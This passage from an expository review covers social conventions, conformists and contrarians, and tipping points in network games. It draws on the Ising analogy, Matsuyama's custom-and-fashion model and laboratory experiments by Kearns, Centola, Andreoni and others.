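People also make choices that do not pay, and a tool from physics describes what happens when they do so often. In a magnet, every atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat makes atoms flip at random. Physicists describe this with the Ising model. Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone (2024), in *Asymmetric games on networks*, show that a network game with noisy choices is the same model. In their version, a person picks A with probability

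1 / (1 + e^(−*r*(*u* − *v*))),

where *u* and *v* are her average payoffs per neighbour from A and B. The number *r* measures how closely she follows her payoffs. At *r* = 0 she tosses a coin, and as *r* grows she approaches best response.

The payoffs determine how strongly neighbouring atoms pull on each other, with a strength of (*a* − *d* + *b* − *c*)/4. This is 1/2 for the same-view table and −1/2 for the different-view table, where neighbours push each other to point in opposite directions. A preference bonus acts like an outside magnetic field, and a lower *r* acts like a higher temperature. The analogy is exact only if the pull is the same for everyone, which rules out a mixture of people who like to agree and people who like to differ.

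A population can lose its consensus when people choose too erratically, much as a magnet loses its magnetism when it gets too hot. In a large, well-mixed population with same-view payoffs, a majority forms only if *r* is above 2. At *r* = 2, someone who sees everyone else holding A still picks B about 12 per cent of the time. If people are more erratic than that, the population stays evenly split, although everybody would gain from agreeing. At *r* = 3, the same person picks B about 5 per cent of the time, and the larger side settles at 93 per cent of the population. An even split is therefore weak evidence that people like to differ, unless their choices are known to follow their payoffs fairly closely.

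In sparse networks, even less noise is enough to prevent a majority. A favoured view spreads quickly along a line, but when payoffs are equal, no lasting majority forms on a long line at any level of noise above zero, as physicists have known since the 1920s. A person between a stretch of A-holders and a stretch of B-holders has one neighbour of each kind and no reason to prefer either view, so the boundaries between stretches drift at random.

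Zimmaro and colleagues apply the model to a version of the battle of the sexes, in which matching on one's preferred view gives a payoff of 1 and matching on the other gives *S*, which is less than 1. In their simulations, 1,000 people had 30 neighbours each, 40 per cent preferred A, and everyone started with her preferred view. They measured polarisation as the difference between the share of A-supporters who held A and the share of B-supporters who did. Under best response, an A-supporter who sees 40 per cent holding A and 60 per cent holding B keeps A only if 0.4 is more than 0.6*S*, so the camps should stay polarised if *S* is below about 0.67.

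Polarisation rose steadily with *r* when preferences were strong. When preferences were weak, it rose at first, as people became careful enough to follow their own tastes, then fell almost to zero once they followed their payoffs closely enough for the larger camp to win over the smaller one. Some simulated populations reached near-consensus even where the calculation for a well-mixed population predicted lasting polarisation. Zimmaro and colleagues attribute this partly to each person having a limited number of neighbours. Some A-supporters happen to have fewer A-holders around them than average, and when they abandon A, their neighbours have more reason to do the same.

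## Theory: conformists and contrarians in one population

In most of the models so far, either everyone in a population wants to match the people they meet or everyone wants to differ from them. Real groups usually contain both kinds of people. Here, a conformist is a person with same-view payoffs and a contrarian is a person with different-view payoffs.

### One conformist meets one contrarian

Let Ana be a conformist and Ben a contrarian, with Ana's payoff first in each cell:

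| | Ben holds A | Ben holds B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana holds A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Ana holds B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose both hold A. Ben earns nothing, so he switches to B. Now Ana earns nothing, so she follows him. Ben goes back to A, Ana follows again, and after four switches they are where they began. In every cell, one of them gains by switching, so no pair of fixed views is an equilibrium. Game theorists call this game matching pennies, because one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. In its only equilibrium, which is mixed, each player holds each view with probability one half and earns 1/2 on average. One player earns only when the other doesn't, so this is a game of pure conflict, unlike the games in the tables where both players want to match or both want to differ.

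The loop of four switches also means that the game has no potential, because a potential would have to be higher at the end of the loop than at the start. In *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*, Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2019) prove that when everyone in a group meets everyone else, the game has no potential if the group contains at least one person of each type. The argument that people of a single type must stop revising their choices therefore does not carry over to mixed groups.

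### Custom and fashion

The economist Kiminori Matsuyama worked out what happens in a large mixed population in *Custom versus Fashion* (1991, revised 1992). Let *s* be the share of conformists. People may meet their own type more or less often than chance would suggest, so let meetings between the types have weight *w* and meetings within a type have weight 1 − *w*. A conformist then meets conformists and contrarians in the ratio

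(1 − *w*)*s* : *w*(1 − *s*),

and a contrarian meets them in the ratio

*ws* : (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*).

At *w* = 1/2 the population is well-mixed. A value above 1/2 could describe a few trendsetters who are visible to a large public but seldom see one another.

At any moment a small fraction of people reconsider, and each chooses the best response to what she sees. The outcome depends only on *s* and *w*.

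If *s* = 0.7 and *w* = 0.4, conformists have 78 per cent of their meetings with one another, and contrarians have 61 per cent of theirs with conformists. Suppose all conformists hold A and all contrarians hold B. Both groups then mostly meet people who hold A, so conformists keep A and contrarians keep B. The population has a lasting custom that the conformists set and the contrarians reject. The custom could equally well have been B, depending on where the population started. In general, conformists keep their opinion if (1 − *w*)*s* > *w*(1 − *s*), which simplifies to *s* > *w*. Contrarians keep theirs if *ws* > (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*), which simplifies to *s* + *w* > 1.

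Contrarians who mostly meet other contrarians can't all reject the custom, because they would then agree with one another. With *s* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.3, all conformists hold A, while 36 per cent of contrarians hold A and 64 per cent hold B. Half the people a contrarian meets then hold A and half hold B.

When *s* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.7, conformists have 78 per cent of their meetings with contrarians, so they follow the contrarians, who try to differ from them. If A gains a lead among the conformists, the contrarians switch to B, the conformists follow them, and the contrarians switch back to A. Each swing is less than 40 per cent as large as the one before, and the population settles with half of each type holding each view.

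The swings don't die out if conformists are in the majority but mostly meet contrarians. With *s* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.8, conformists have 73 per cent of their meetings with contrarians, and contrarians have 86 per cent of theirs with conformists. When 61 per cent of conformists and 46 per cent of contrarians hold A, the contrarians are already leaving A and the conformists begin to leave it too. After 0.16 units of time, A is down to 52 per cent among conformists and 39 per cent among contrarians. A is now in the minority among the people contrarians meet, so they start taking it up again. The conformists keep leaving for another 0.29 units, until 54 per cent of contrarians hold A, and then they start returning to it as well. The same sequence follows with A and B swapped, and a full cycle takes 0.9 units of time. The contrarians always turn first and the conformists follow, as in Matsuyama's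 account of fashion.

| Weight on meetings between types | Share of conformists | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 | Both types split evenly |
| Above 1/2 | Between 1/2 and *w* | Fashion cycles that contrarians lead |
| Above 1/2 | Above *w* | A custom that all contrarians reject |
| Below 1/2 | Above 1 − *w* | A custom that all contrarians reject |
| Below 1/2 | Below 1 − *w* | A custom among conformists, while contrarians split unevenly |

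In a well-mixed population, the range that gives cycles disappears. A custom forms if conformists are the majority, and otherwise the population splits evenly.

The model's weakest assumption, when applied to fashion, is that nobody looks ahead. A conformist who understood the cycle could switch as soon as the contrarians turned, and a contrarian who expected that might move earlier still. Matsuyama's cycles therefore fit people who react to trends better than they fit people who forecast them.

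### When most people want to be in the minority

The same boundary at one half appears in a model where each person makes a single, irreversible choice. Holme and Jo (2016), in *Collective decision making with a mix of majority and minority seekers*, simulated 10,000 people choosing between two sides, A and B. Everyone starts with a leaning. At each step a random person looks at someone else's current leaning and adds one to a running tally if it is towards A, or subtracts one if it is towards B. Once her tally is far enough from zero, she decides. Majority-seekers take the side their tally favours, and minority-seekers take the opposite side. None of them knows how many minority-seekers there are.

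Suppose A has the early lead and everyone's tally correctly favours it. If 49 per cent are minority-seekers, they choose B and end up in the minority, the other 51 per cent end up in the majority, and everyone gets what they wanted. But if 51 per cent are minority-seekers and choose B, it becomes the majority side and nobody gets what they wanted. In the simulations where anyone could meet anyone, the share of satisfied people fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as minority-seekers passed half the population.

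When the share φ of minority-seekers is above 1/2, at least φ − 1/2 of the population must be disappointed, because at most half can be in the minority. The largest share of people who could have been satisfied is therefore 3/2 − φ, or 99 per cent when φ = 0.51. For larger φ, the share who are actually satisfied rises back towards one half, because more people decide late enough to notice that the early deciders have moved to B.

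This collapse comes more from the decision rule than from the payoffs. Holme and Jo point out that people who knew that minority-seekers were in the majority would do better to toss a coin. If people could revise their choices, as in Matsuyama's model, a well-mixed population would drift to an even split where everyone gets what they want half the time. Holme and Jo concede that a minority-seeker may not mind much being in a majority of 51 per cent, though they mention voting as a case where a narrow majority takes everything.

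Far fewer contrarians can break up a majority if people see only small samples of opinion. In Galam's model of discussion groups, as *Sociophysics and the Forming of Public Opinion* (2008) describes it, contrarians oppose whatever the others in their group think. With groups of three and a share *c* of contrarians, a view held by *x* of the population has a share of

(1 − *c*)*M* + *c*(1 − *M*), where *M* = 3*x*² − 2*x*³,

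after one round of discussion. Here *M* is the chance that a group has a majority for that view. With 10 per cent contrarians, the population settles at about 85 per cent on one view and 15 per cent on the other. Above one sixth, or 17 per cent, the only stable state is an even split. With groups of five, the formula for *M* changes and this boundary rises to 23 per cent. It approaches 50 per cent as groups grow, since a large group almost always has the same majority as the whole population.

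Ding and colleagues report that their populations with contrarians evolve in the same way as Galam's. A model that gives contrarians a payoff for being in the minority can therefore produce the same results as one that simply has them take the opposite view.

Contrarians can also help conformists leave a custom that no longer suits them. Suppose everyone holds B, and then A gains a preference bonus of 0.4. In a well-mixed population, conformists will move to A only once 30 per cent hold it, so on their own they stay on B. Contrarians want A as long as fewer than 70 per cent hold it. If contrarians make up 35 per cent of the population, their move to A brings the conformists with them, and the population settles with 70 per cent on A. If they make up only 25 per cent, the conformists never move. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*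 studies this effect on networks where people see only their neighbours' choices and have preferences that change over time. Its examples include the move from fossil-fuel to electric cars.

### Small groups that never settle

Matsuyama's populations are infinitely large. In a finite group, whether there is any state that satisfies everyone can depend on a single person.

Vanelli and colleagues give an exact test for whether an equilibrium exists in groups where everyone meets everyone and each person has her own threshold. A conformist's threshold is the number of other people who must hold A before she wants it. A contrarian wants A only if the number is below her threshold. If *k* people hold A, each of them sees *k* − 1 others who hold it, and everyone who holds B sees *k*. Conformists with a threshold of *k* − 1 or less must hold A, and those with a threshold of *k* or more must hold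 B. A conformist whose threshold is between *k* − 1 and *k* is not content with either view, because she sees too few A-holders when she holds A and too many when she holds B. A contrarian with the same threshold is content with either. The group has an equilibrium if, for some *k*, there is no such conformist and the number of people who should hold A can equal *k*.

A group of five conformists and five contrarians, all with thresholds at one half, has no equilibrium. Each person sees nine others, so every threshold is 4.5. If exactly five people hold A, no conformist is content, because each sees a majority holding the other opinion. If six or more hold A, the conformists prefer A and the contrarians prefer B, but then only five people would hold A. If four or fewer hold A, the contrarians prefer A and the conformists prefer B, which again gives five. The members therefore keep switching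 forever. If one contrarian became a conformist, there would be an equilibrium with all six conformists holding A and the four contrarians holding B. In general, a mixed group with an even number of people and thresholds at one half has an equilibrium only if conformists outnumber contrarians. With an odd number, people can see a tie, which gives them no reason to switch, so there is always an equilibrium.

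Whether thresholds vary matters as much as the mix of types. In a very large population where everyone's threshold is one half and 70 per cent are conformists, the result is a custom with 70 per cent on one view. Now suppose that the thresholds of both types are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. If a share *z* of people hold A, then a share *z* of conformists and 1 − *z* of contrarians want it, so an equilibrium needs

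0.7*z* + 0.3(1 − *z*) = *z*.

The only solution is *z* = 1/2, so the custom disappears even though most people are conformists. Vanelli and colleagues show that when thresholds are spread like this, any mixture of the two types ends in an even split.

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi asked whether the endless switching seen in small groups persists as a group grows. In their example, 40 per cent of people are contrarians who want option A as long as no more than 88.5 per cent of the population hold it. Another 10 per cent are conformists who want A only if at least 89 per cent hold it. The other half are conformists with much lower thresholds, who adopt A and keep it. In a group of 30, the two high thresholds are 26.55 and 26.7 people. With 27 people on A, the three demanding conformists can never be content, and the group cannot settle at any other number either, so the switching never stops. In a group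 of 240, the thresholds are 212.4 and 213.6, and the group can settle with 213 people on A, made up of the 120 undemanding conformists and 93 of the 96 contrarians.

They simulated this population at sizes from 30 to 3,840, with 100 runs at each size. The gap between the highest and lowest share of A narrowed as the population grew. They also prove that in any well-mixed population of conformists and contrarians, such fluctuations almost surely vanish as the population becomes very large.

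This is consistent with Matsuyama's cycles, which need a population that is not well-mixed. If everybody sees the same share of A, that share alone determines whether it rises or falls next. A large population therefore cannot pass through 55 per cent on the way up and again on the way down. In Matsuyama's model conformists and contrarians see different mixtures of people, so the overall share of A can rise from 55 per cent at one time and fall from it at another.

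A third type of person makes the outcome harder to predict. Le, Rajaee and Ramazi (2022), in *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals*, add imitators, who copy whoever earns the most. One of their groups, with 20 imitators, 29 contrarians and 26 conformists, has four equilibria, in which 24, 30, 36 or 46 people choose the first option. In the equilibrium with 30, the imitators split 15 to 5 between the two options. Le and colleagues find that such divided states are unlikely to be stable, and that a group may keep fluctuating even if it could have reached an equilibrium.

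### Networks with both types

Ramazi, Riehl and Cao proved in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions* (2016) that a population of only conformists or only contrarians eventually stops switching, whatever the network and thresholds, even if some people revise at the same time. They conclude that irregular networks and varied thresholds cannot by themselves cause endless switching, which needs another factor, such as imitation or the presence of both types.

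A network with both types can still settle. Ana and Ben, playing matching pennies alone, never settle, but they can if Ana also has a conformist friend, Cal, who knows nobody else. If Ana and Cal hold A and Ben holds B, Ana sees one neighbour with each view and has no reason to switch. Cal agrees with Ana and Ben differs from her, as each of them wants.

Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games*, turn this into a general condition. When people choose by whether the share of their neighbours holding a view is above or below one half, a network has an equilibrium if every conformist has at least half of her links to other conformists. Morris used this property, cohesion, to describe groups that resist a new view. The conformists can then all hold A whatever the contrarians do. Only the contrarians still revise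 their choices, and they eventually stop because a population of contrarians always reaches an equilibrium. In a group where everyone meets everyone, the condition is met when conformists outnumber contrarians. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) applies the same reasoning to mixed networks and also finds that cohesion is sufficient.

Cohesion is not necessary for an equilibrium, however. In an example from Arditti and colleagues with five conformists and one contrarian, removing one link between two conformists breaks the cohesion condition but leaves an equilibrium, and removing a second link leaves none. A network can therefore lose its last equilibrium when two people stop interacting, even if nobody's preferences change.

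A network may also have an equilibrium and never reach it. In another of their examples, with nine conformists and one contrarian, the population never settles if it starts with four conformists on A and four on B. Suppose these eight form two close groups of four, one holding each view. The ninth conformist, Dina, has one friend in each group, and the contrarian knows only her. Her two friends cancel out, so the contrarian's view decides hers. She follows him, he moves away, and she follows again. The two of them play matching pennies forever, while the two groups never change. If all nine conformists had started with A, only the contrarian would ever have needed to move.

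Arditti and colleagues rule out such traps with a further condition, called indecomposability. It requires that, for any division of the conformists into two camps, at least one conformist would want to change camps even if all the contrarians she knows took her side. Opposed camps like Dina's friends then cannot last. If a network meets both conditions, the population can reach a custom among the conformists from any starting point.

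### Both motives in one person

The same person may want to fit in without being a copy of everybody else. Golman, Bugbee and colleagues (2020), in *Hipsters and the Cool*, model people who want to be similar to those around them but identical to none of them. They have many options to choose from instead of two. An option is a position on a scale, or on several scales at once, such as the shade of a shirt. A person's payoff from position *x* is

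−(*x* − average position)² − λ · (number of others at exactly *x*),

where λ is the strength of her wish to be unique. Now and then somebody notices a position that would pay her more and moves there.

In a well-mixed population, people always stop changing positions eventually. Golman and colleagues prove this by finding a potential for the game, as others did for populations with only one motive. People end up spread around a common average, with several at each position near the middle. A wish for uniqueness therefore preserves variety, but it doesn't by itself make fashions change.

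On a network, people compare themselves only with those they watch. Suppose Ana watches only Ben, Ben watches only Cal, and Cal watches only Ana, and let λ be 1.5. Each person's penalty is 1.5 for being identical to the person they watch, 1 for being one step away, and 4 for being two steps away, so everyone wants to be exactly one step away. On a single scale, if Ben is at an even number, Ana wants an odd one, and vice versa. Three people in a ring cannot all differ in this way, for the same reason that three contrarians in a one-way ring can't settle on two views. If they stand at 0, 1 and 2, Ana and Ben are content, but Cal is two steps from Ana. He may move to 1, joining Ben, who then moves to 0 or 2, and so on. The three keep moving along the scale, staying near one another but never settling.

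The theorem requires both motives, because if λ is zero, everyone on any network can hold the same position and nobody will want to change it.

A ring of three people is a very artificial network, so Golman and colleagues also simulated 25 networks of 100 people. In these networks a person watched at most between three and seven others, and people tended to watch friends of friends. They ran 750 trials for each of three values of λ:

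| Strength of the wish to be unique (λ) | Trials that came to rest within a million steps |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 1% |

When everyone watched everyone, all 90 trials came to rest within 2,000 steps, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain the results on networks. Some networks came to rest in some trials but not in others. This suggests that such a population may have an equilibrium but wander into a set of states from which it can no longer reach it, much as Dina and the contrarian did.

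In this model, popularity drifts, and a change in one direction tends to continue for a while, whereas in Matsuyama's cycles two views take turns at regular intervals. People remain varied but usually resemble their neighbours. Golman and colleagues argue that names and clothes rise and fall more like this than by alternating between two options. Everybody in their model has the same motives, so there is no separate class of trendsetters.

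Local contact produces the drift only when influence is lopsided, as it is when people watch others who do not watch them back. If watching is always mutual and everyone has the same number of friends, any two friends pull on each other equally strongly. The game then has a potential again, and the population comes to rest on any such network.

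## Laboratory experiments with people

The models so far predict what people would do given certain payoffs. In a laboratory, an experimenter can create these payoffs by paying people to match or to differ, and can decide who sees whom. The experiments then show whether people revise their choices as the models assume.

### The same students, paid to agree and to differ

In *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus* (2010), Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik gave the same 36 students two tasks. Each student controlled the colour of one point in a network and saw only the colours of her neighbours. In an agreement round, all 36 had to end on the same colour, while in a differentiation round, each student's colour had to differ from those of all her neighbours. A round lasted at most three minutes, and each student earned two dollars if the whole group succeeded and nothing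 if it failed.

The basic network was a chain of six groups of six. Each student had links to everyone else in her group, and one member of each group also had a link to her counterpart in the next group. Judd and colleagues then rewired the network by moving one end of each link inside a group, with probability *q*, to a random person. The groups are intact at *q* = 0 and almost entirely gone at *q* = 1, but the number of links is always 95. They made three networks for each of six values of *q*, and the students did both tasks on all 18. The software shuffled the colours separately for each student, so nobody could solve an agreement round by reusing the colour from the last one.

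The students solved all 18 differentiation rounds and 17 of the 18 agreement rounds. As the links became more random, agreement took less time and differentiation took more. Both effects were statistically significant when Judd and colleagues compared the three lower values of *q* with the three higher ones.

Simulated players reconsidered at random moments and chose the colour that caused the fewest conflicts with their neighbours, which is the best response in both tasks. This simple rule reproduced the direction of the effect in each task and the reversal in which task was harder, but Judd and colleagues could not find a simple model that closely matched the actual times.

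In the agreement rounds on tight groups, the students quickly cut the nine available colours to two or three. Each group agreed internally, and most of the round was a standoff between groups. If everyone played best response, a standoff between intact groups would last forever, as in the earlier example of two groups of six, but the students resolved it in two of the three rounds with intact groups.

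The way Judd and colleagues paid the students probably explains this. Nobody earned anything until all 36 agreed, so a student lost nothing by abandoning her own group's colour. Some even tried colours nobody else was using. In the one round that failed, a single orange group held out against a large blue majority. The group eventually gave in, but by then orange had spread to other groups, and near the end it was the majority colour.

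These results seem to contradict Montanari and Saberi's finding that new behaviour takes hold more slowly on networks full of long-range links. But they studied how a better behaviour replaces an established one, and the better behaviour needs tight clusters to get started. The students had no established or better colour. Their problem was that clusters had already settled on different colours, and long-range links help to break up such local agreements.

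The result for differentiation is harder to interpret, because the number of colours changed along with the network. Judd and colleagues always offered the smallest number that made a solution possible. A group of six in which everyone sees everyone needs six colours, whereas a random network with 95 links among 36 people usually needs only three or four. In an intact group, a student with a conflict could look at the other five and take the colour none of them was using. In a random network she also had about five neighbours, but they often used all the available colours between them. So some of the extra difficulty may come from having fewer colours rather than from the long-distance links. Agreement rounds always offered nine colours, which makes it hard to say which task was harder overall.

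Earlier experiments found that adding links makes colouring easier. That is compatible with Judd and colleagues' result, since they moved links without adding any.

The differentiation task also differs from the different-view game with two views. With only two colours, a tight group of six cannot avoid conflicts. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) simulated the two-colour task on networks where a solution without conflicts exists, in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*. Their smallest example of deadlock has two linked people who each have two other contacts. If the linked pair hold A and their four other contacts hold B, each of the pair has one conflict and would have two after switching, so neither switches. From a random start, players who choose the colour with the fewest conflicts end in this deadlock 24 per cent of the time.

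Occasional random choices break the deadlock, and people seem to make them unprompted. Jones and colleagues cite an early colouring experiment in which players often chose colours that temporarily increased conflicts but led to a solution. In another, adding a few bots that sometimes chose at random reduced conflicts among human players, though the wrong amount of randomness made things worse.

### When people prefer different outcomes

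*Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (Kearns, Judd and colleagues, 2009) had already studied groups whose members, unlike the students in the agreement rounds, had a reason to care which colour won. In each of 81 rounds, 36 students had one minute to agree on red or blue. A student with a weak preference earned $1.25 if everyone agreed on her colour and $0.75 if everyone agreed on the other. A student with a strong preference earned $1.50 or $0.50. Nobody earned anything without unanimity, so the game was a battle of the sexes played on a network.

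The students agreed in 55 of the 81 rounds, after 44 seconds on average. In 54 of the rounds, half the students preferred each colour, and they agreed in 31 of these. They agreed in 14 of the 18 rounds in which they had twice as many links to the opposite camp as to their own, and in 17 of the 36 in which they had at least as many links to their own camp as to the other. The theory of cohesive groups would predict this difference.

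The strength of the preferences mattered too. Across all the networks, the students agreed in 14 of 27 rounds when both camps had strong preferences and in 19 of 27 when both had weak ones. This difference fits the simulations by Zimmaro and colleagues, in which strong preferences kept camps apart, but a gap of five rounds could easily be chance. When only one camp had strong preferences, the students agreed in 22 of 27 rounds, and in 18 of those they agreed on that camp's colour.

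In the other 27 rounds, Kearns and colleagues gave the minority preference to the 6, 9 or 14 students with the most links. The students agreed in 24 of these rounds, always on the minority's colour. Typically, they first rushed towards the majority's colour and then switched to the minority's. Because people in these experiments react to the colours their neighbours show, and well-connected people have many neighbours, six people out of 36 can look like a majority to many of the others.

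A rule that combines preference and social influence described the rounds fairly well. Each simulated player chose a colour with probability proportional to the amount it paid her multiplied by the share of her neighbours who held it. If a player earns $1.50 for red and $0.50 for blue, and 40 per cent of her neighbours hold red, then red scores 1.50 × 0.4 = 0.6 and blue scores 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.3. She therefore picks red two times out of three, although most of her neighbours hold blue. The time simulated groups took to agree had a correlation of 0.60 with the time the students took.

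In the 2009 experiment, students who stuck to their preferred colour while in a local minority earned more on average. But in the later experiment by Judd and colleagues, people who stuck to an unpopular colour in agreement rounds had less influence on the others. The difference makes sense, because nobody in the later experiment had a preferred colour to hold out for. Even the student who earned the most in 2009 got her preferred colour in only 28 of the 55 successful rounds and gave in during the other 27.

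*Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics* (Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese, 2022) describes a similar task, run online with 342 groups of seven. Members had up to 50 rounds to agree on blue or yellow, and the bonus shrank with every round. In some groups one member, the leader, could earn an extra 50 cents if the group chose a particular colour. In others, two members could earn such bonuses for opposite colours.

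Of the 103 groups with a leader, 76 per cent agreed, and 73 per cent of those chose the leader's colour. Having a leader did not speed up agreement. Having two opposed members slowed it, but 65 per cent of the 120 groups with such a pair still agreed. About 3 per cent ran out of rounds, and nearly all the rest ended because somebody left the study. Among groups whose members all stayed, about 95 per cent agreed, whether or not two members were opposed.

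Groups with 14 links reached agreement faster than groups with 8, but not in random networks with two opposed members. Unlike in the experiment by Kearns and colleagues, a good position in the network gave no detectable advantage. The better-connected of the two opponents won only 42 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from one half. A group of seven may be too small for one opponent to have a much better position than the other.

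Members without a colour bonus mostly followed the majority of their neighbours and kept their last choice in a tie. This rule correctly predicted about three in four of their decisions. Members with a bonus rarely yielded to a simple majority. They yielded more often when nearly all their neighbours opposed them and when time was running out.

### How large a committed minority has to be

Unlike opinionated members, who could still be persuaded, the members of a committed minority hold their view whatever others do. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested how large such a minority must be to overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and formed ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money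 if they didn't, with no bonus for agreement across the group. These are same-view payoffs in a well-mixed population.

Every group soon settled on one name. Centola and colleagues then added confederates who all used one new name throughout. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and on average only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name in the final round. In the other five groups they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

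With same-view payoffs and no preference bonus, the tipping share is one half, so a quarter seems too small. The explanation is that people see only samples. In the model that Centola and colleagues use, each person remembers her last *M* partners and picks the name that would have paid best against them. Let *C* be the share of confederates and *x* the share of all the names in use that are new. Write *f*(*x*) for the chance that the new name is the more common one in somebody's memory. The group is at rest if

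*x* = *C* + (1 − *C*) *f*(*x*).

Suppose *M* = 12 and people toss a coin when their memory is evenly split. With 20 per cent confederates, the equation holds at *x* = 21 per cent, where fewer than 2 per cent of the ordinary members use the new name at any moment. With 25 per cent confederates, about 3 per cent of the ordinary members see mostly the new name by chance and adopt it. That raises *x* to about 28 per cent, where about 5 per cent adopt it, and the process continues until everybody has. The boundary between these two outcomes is about 24 per cent confederates, close to the 24.3 per cent that Centola and colleagues found for large simulated populations.

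The required minority depends on how many past partners people remember. With a memory of three partners, the same equation gives one ninth, or 11 per cent. Simulations in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) confirm that the required minority generally grows with memory length. Centola and colleagues estimated from their participants' choices that they remembered 9 to 13 partners, and the model predicted 80 per cent of those choices with this memory length.

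The results with failed minorities fit best response to a remembered sample much better than copying the last partner. In the experiment, the few converts went back to the old name. If ordinary members copied their last partner, a minority of any size would eventually win, since it never changes and everyone else sometimes does. With 20 per cent confederates, copying would leave only about 1 per cent of ordinary members using the old name after 20 rounds.

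Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied change without confederates. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, nearly all of 20. Students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more for choosing blue, and every group settled on it. Then the students' preferences changed to green one at a time, at a rate everybody knew. When paired students chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and the one whose colour was rarer paid more.

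If *b* is the extra pay for the preferred colour and *p* the largest possible penalty, the tipping share is (1 − *b*/*p*)/2. This is the formula for same-view payoffs with a preference bonus of *b*/*p*. Andreoni and colleagues compared three values:

| Tipping share | Groups that moved to green |
| --- | --- |
| 23% | 5 of 6 |
| 30% | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | 0 of 6 |

The six groups in the last row stayed on blue even though all their members came to prefer green.

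Best response alone cannot explain why the other groups moved, because the first person to switch always does so before the group reaches the tipping share. Andreoni and colleagues therefore assume that people also consider how many rounds sooner the group will change if they switch now. Their estimates of these beliefs imply that about 55 per cent of people would go first at a tipping share of 30 per cent, but only about 1 per cent would at 43 per cent, so a group of 20 would probably have no one willing to start at the higher share. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 groups, and also fits all ten groups of Centola and colleagues.

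Several changes to the rules helped groups with a tipping share of 43 per cent. A poll in which members stated their preferred colour led to change in five of six groups. Telling members which colour people in other groups preferred worked in four. Faster feedback about what others were doing worked in only one, perhaps because members who tried to start a change quickly saw that nobody was following.

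In another version, the students set the penalty themselves. They tended to raise it, especially after losing money in mismatches. Five of these six groups stayed on blue.

Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed the thresholds at which a minority becomes a majority. They found an average of 24 per cent in models and 27 per cent in empirical work, with a range from 10 to 43. Their figures cover only cases in which the minority succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that a minority of 25 per cent will succeed. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports threshold estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent.

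Such figures also measure different things. The 25 per cent in Centola's groups is the share of people who never change their minds, while the tipping shares set by Andreoni and colleagues are the points at which ordinary members gain by switching. Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal value. In simulations of people who tend to keep their habits or follow trends, *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* finds no spread below 19 per cent and fast spread above 25 per cent. Between those values, the delay before a change spreads depends on how many people like to explore.

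### Differing in one population and in two

Hawk-Dove, a game that biologists devised for animals fighting over food, has the same best responses as different-view payoffs. Two Hawks fight, two Doves share, and a Hawk who meets a Dove takes nearly everything. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, used these payoffs for the player named on the left:

| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
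| --- | --- | --- |
| Plays Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Plays Dove | 3 | 9 |

Bramoullé's formula gives a coexistence share of 6/9, or two thirds Hawk. Everyone then earns 5, but would earn 9 if they all played Dove. As with the polluting cities, the population can settle on a mixture that is bad for everyone.

If the population is split into two sides and people meet only members of the other side, the mixture becomes unstable. If slightly more than two thirds of one side play Hawk, the other side does better with Dove, which makes Hawk even more attractive to the first side. In the end one side should play only Hawk and the other only Dove.

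Oprea and colleagues tested both predictions in eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes, in which the students could switch between two neutrally labelled options at any time. In ten periods each student played against all the others. In the other ten, the computer divided them into two sides and each student played only against the other side. The students did not know which arrangement was in force, and their screens looked the same in both.

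With one population, the students settled close to two thirds playing Hawk. With two, they moved clearly towards one population playing Hawk and the other Dove, even though Hawks then earned 15 and Doves 3. An earlier experiment by Friedman, with only 10 to 16 rounds per game, found the two populations close to complete separation in just 14 per cent of cases. Separation therefore seems to need many chances to change strategy.

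Real contacts usually fall between these two arrangements. In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) varied κ, the weight of meetings with the other side, from 0 (own side only) to 1 (other side only). For the same payoffs, the replicator equation predicts that both sides play two thirds Hawk if κ is below 1/2, and that they separate completely, with one side playing only Hawk and the other only Dove, if κ is above 2/3. In between, one side should play only Hawk while the other remains mixed. If the coexistence share were one half, as with the plain different-view table, there would be no middle range, and the two sides would separate whenever they mostly met each other.

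The experiment broadly confirmed this. The sides stayed mixed at low κ, though with fewer Hawks than predicted, and separated most clearly at κ = 1. At κ = 0.8 the separation was weaker than the theory implies, and the point where the sides split varied a lot between sessions. Still, these experiments support the theory that people who gain from differing can form two opposed camps because they mostly meet the other side. If anything, Hawk-Dove is a hard test, since half the people have to accept a much lower payoff. With equal payoffs, as in the meeting of Ana and Ben, people would have less reason to resist the split.

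### What colours and names can say about opinions

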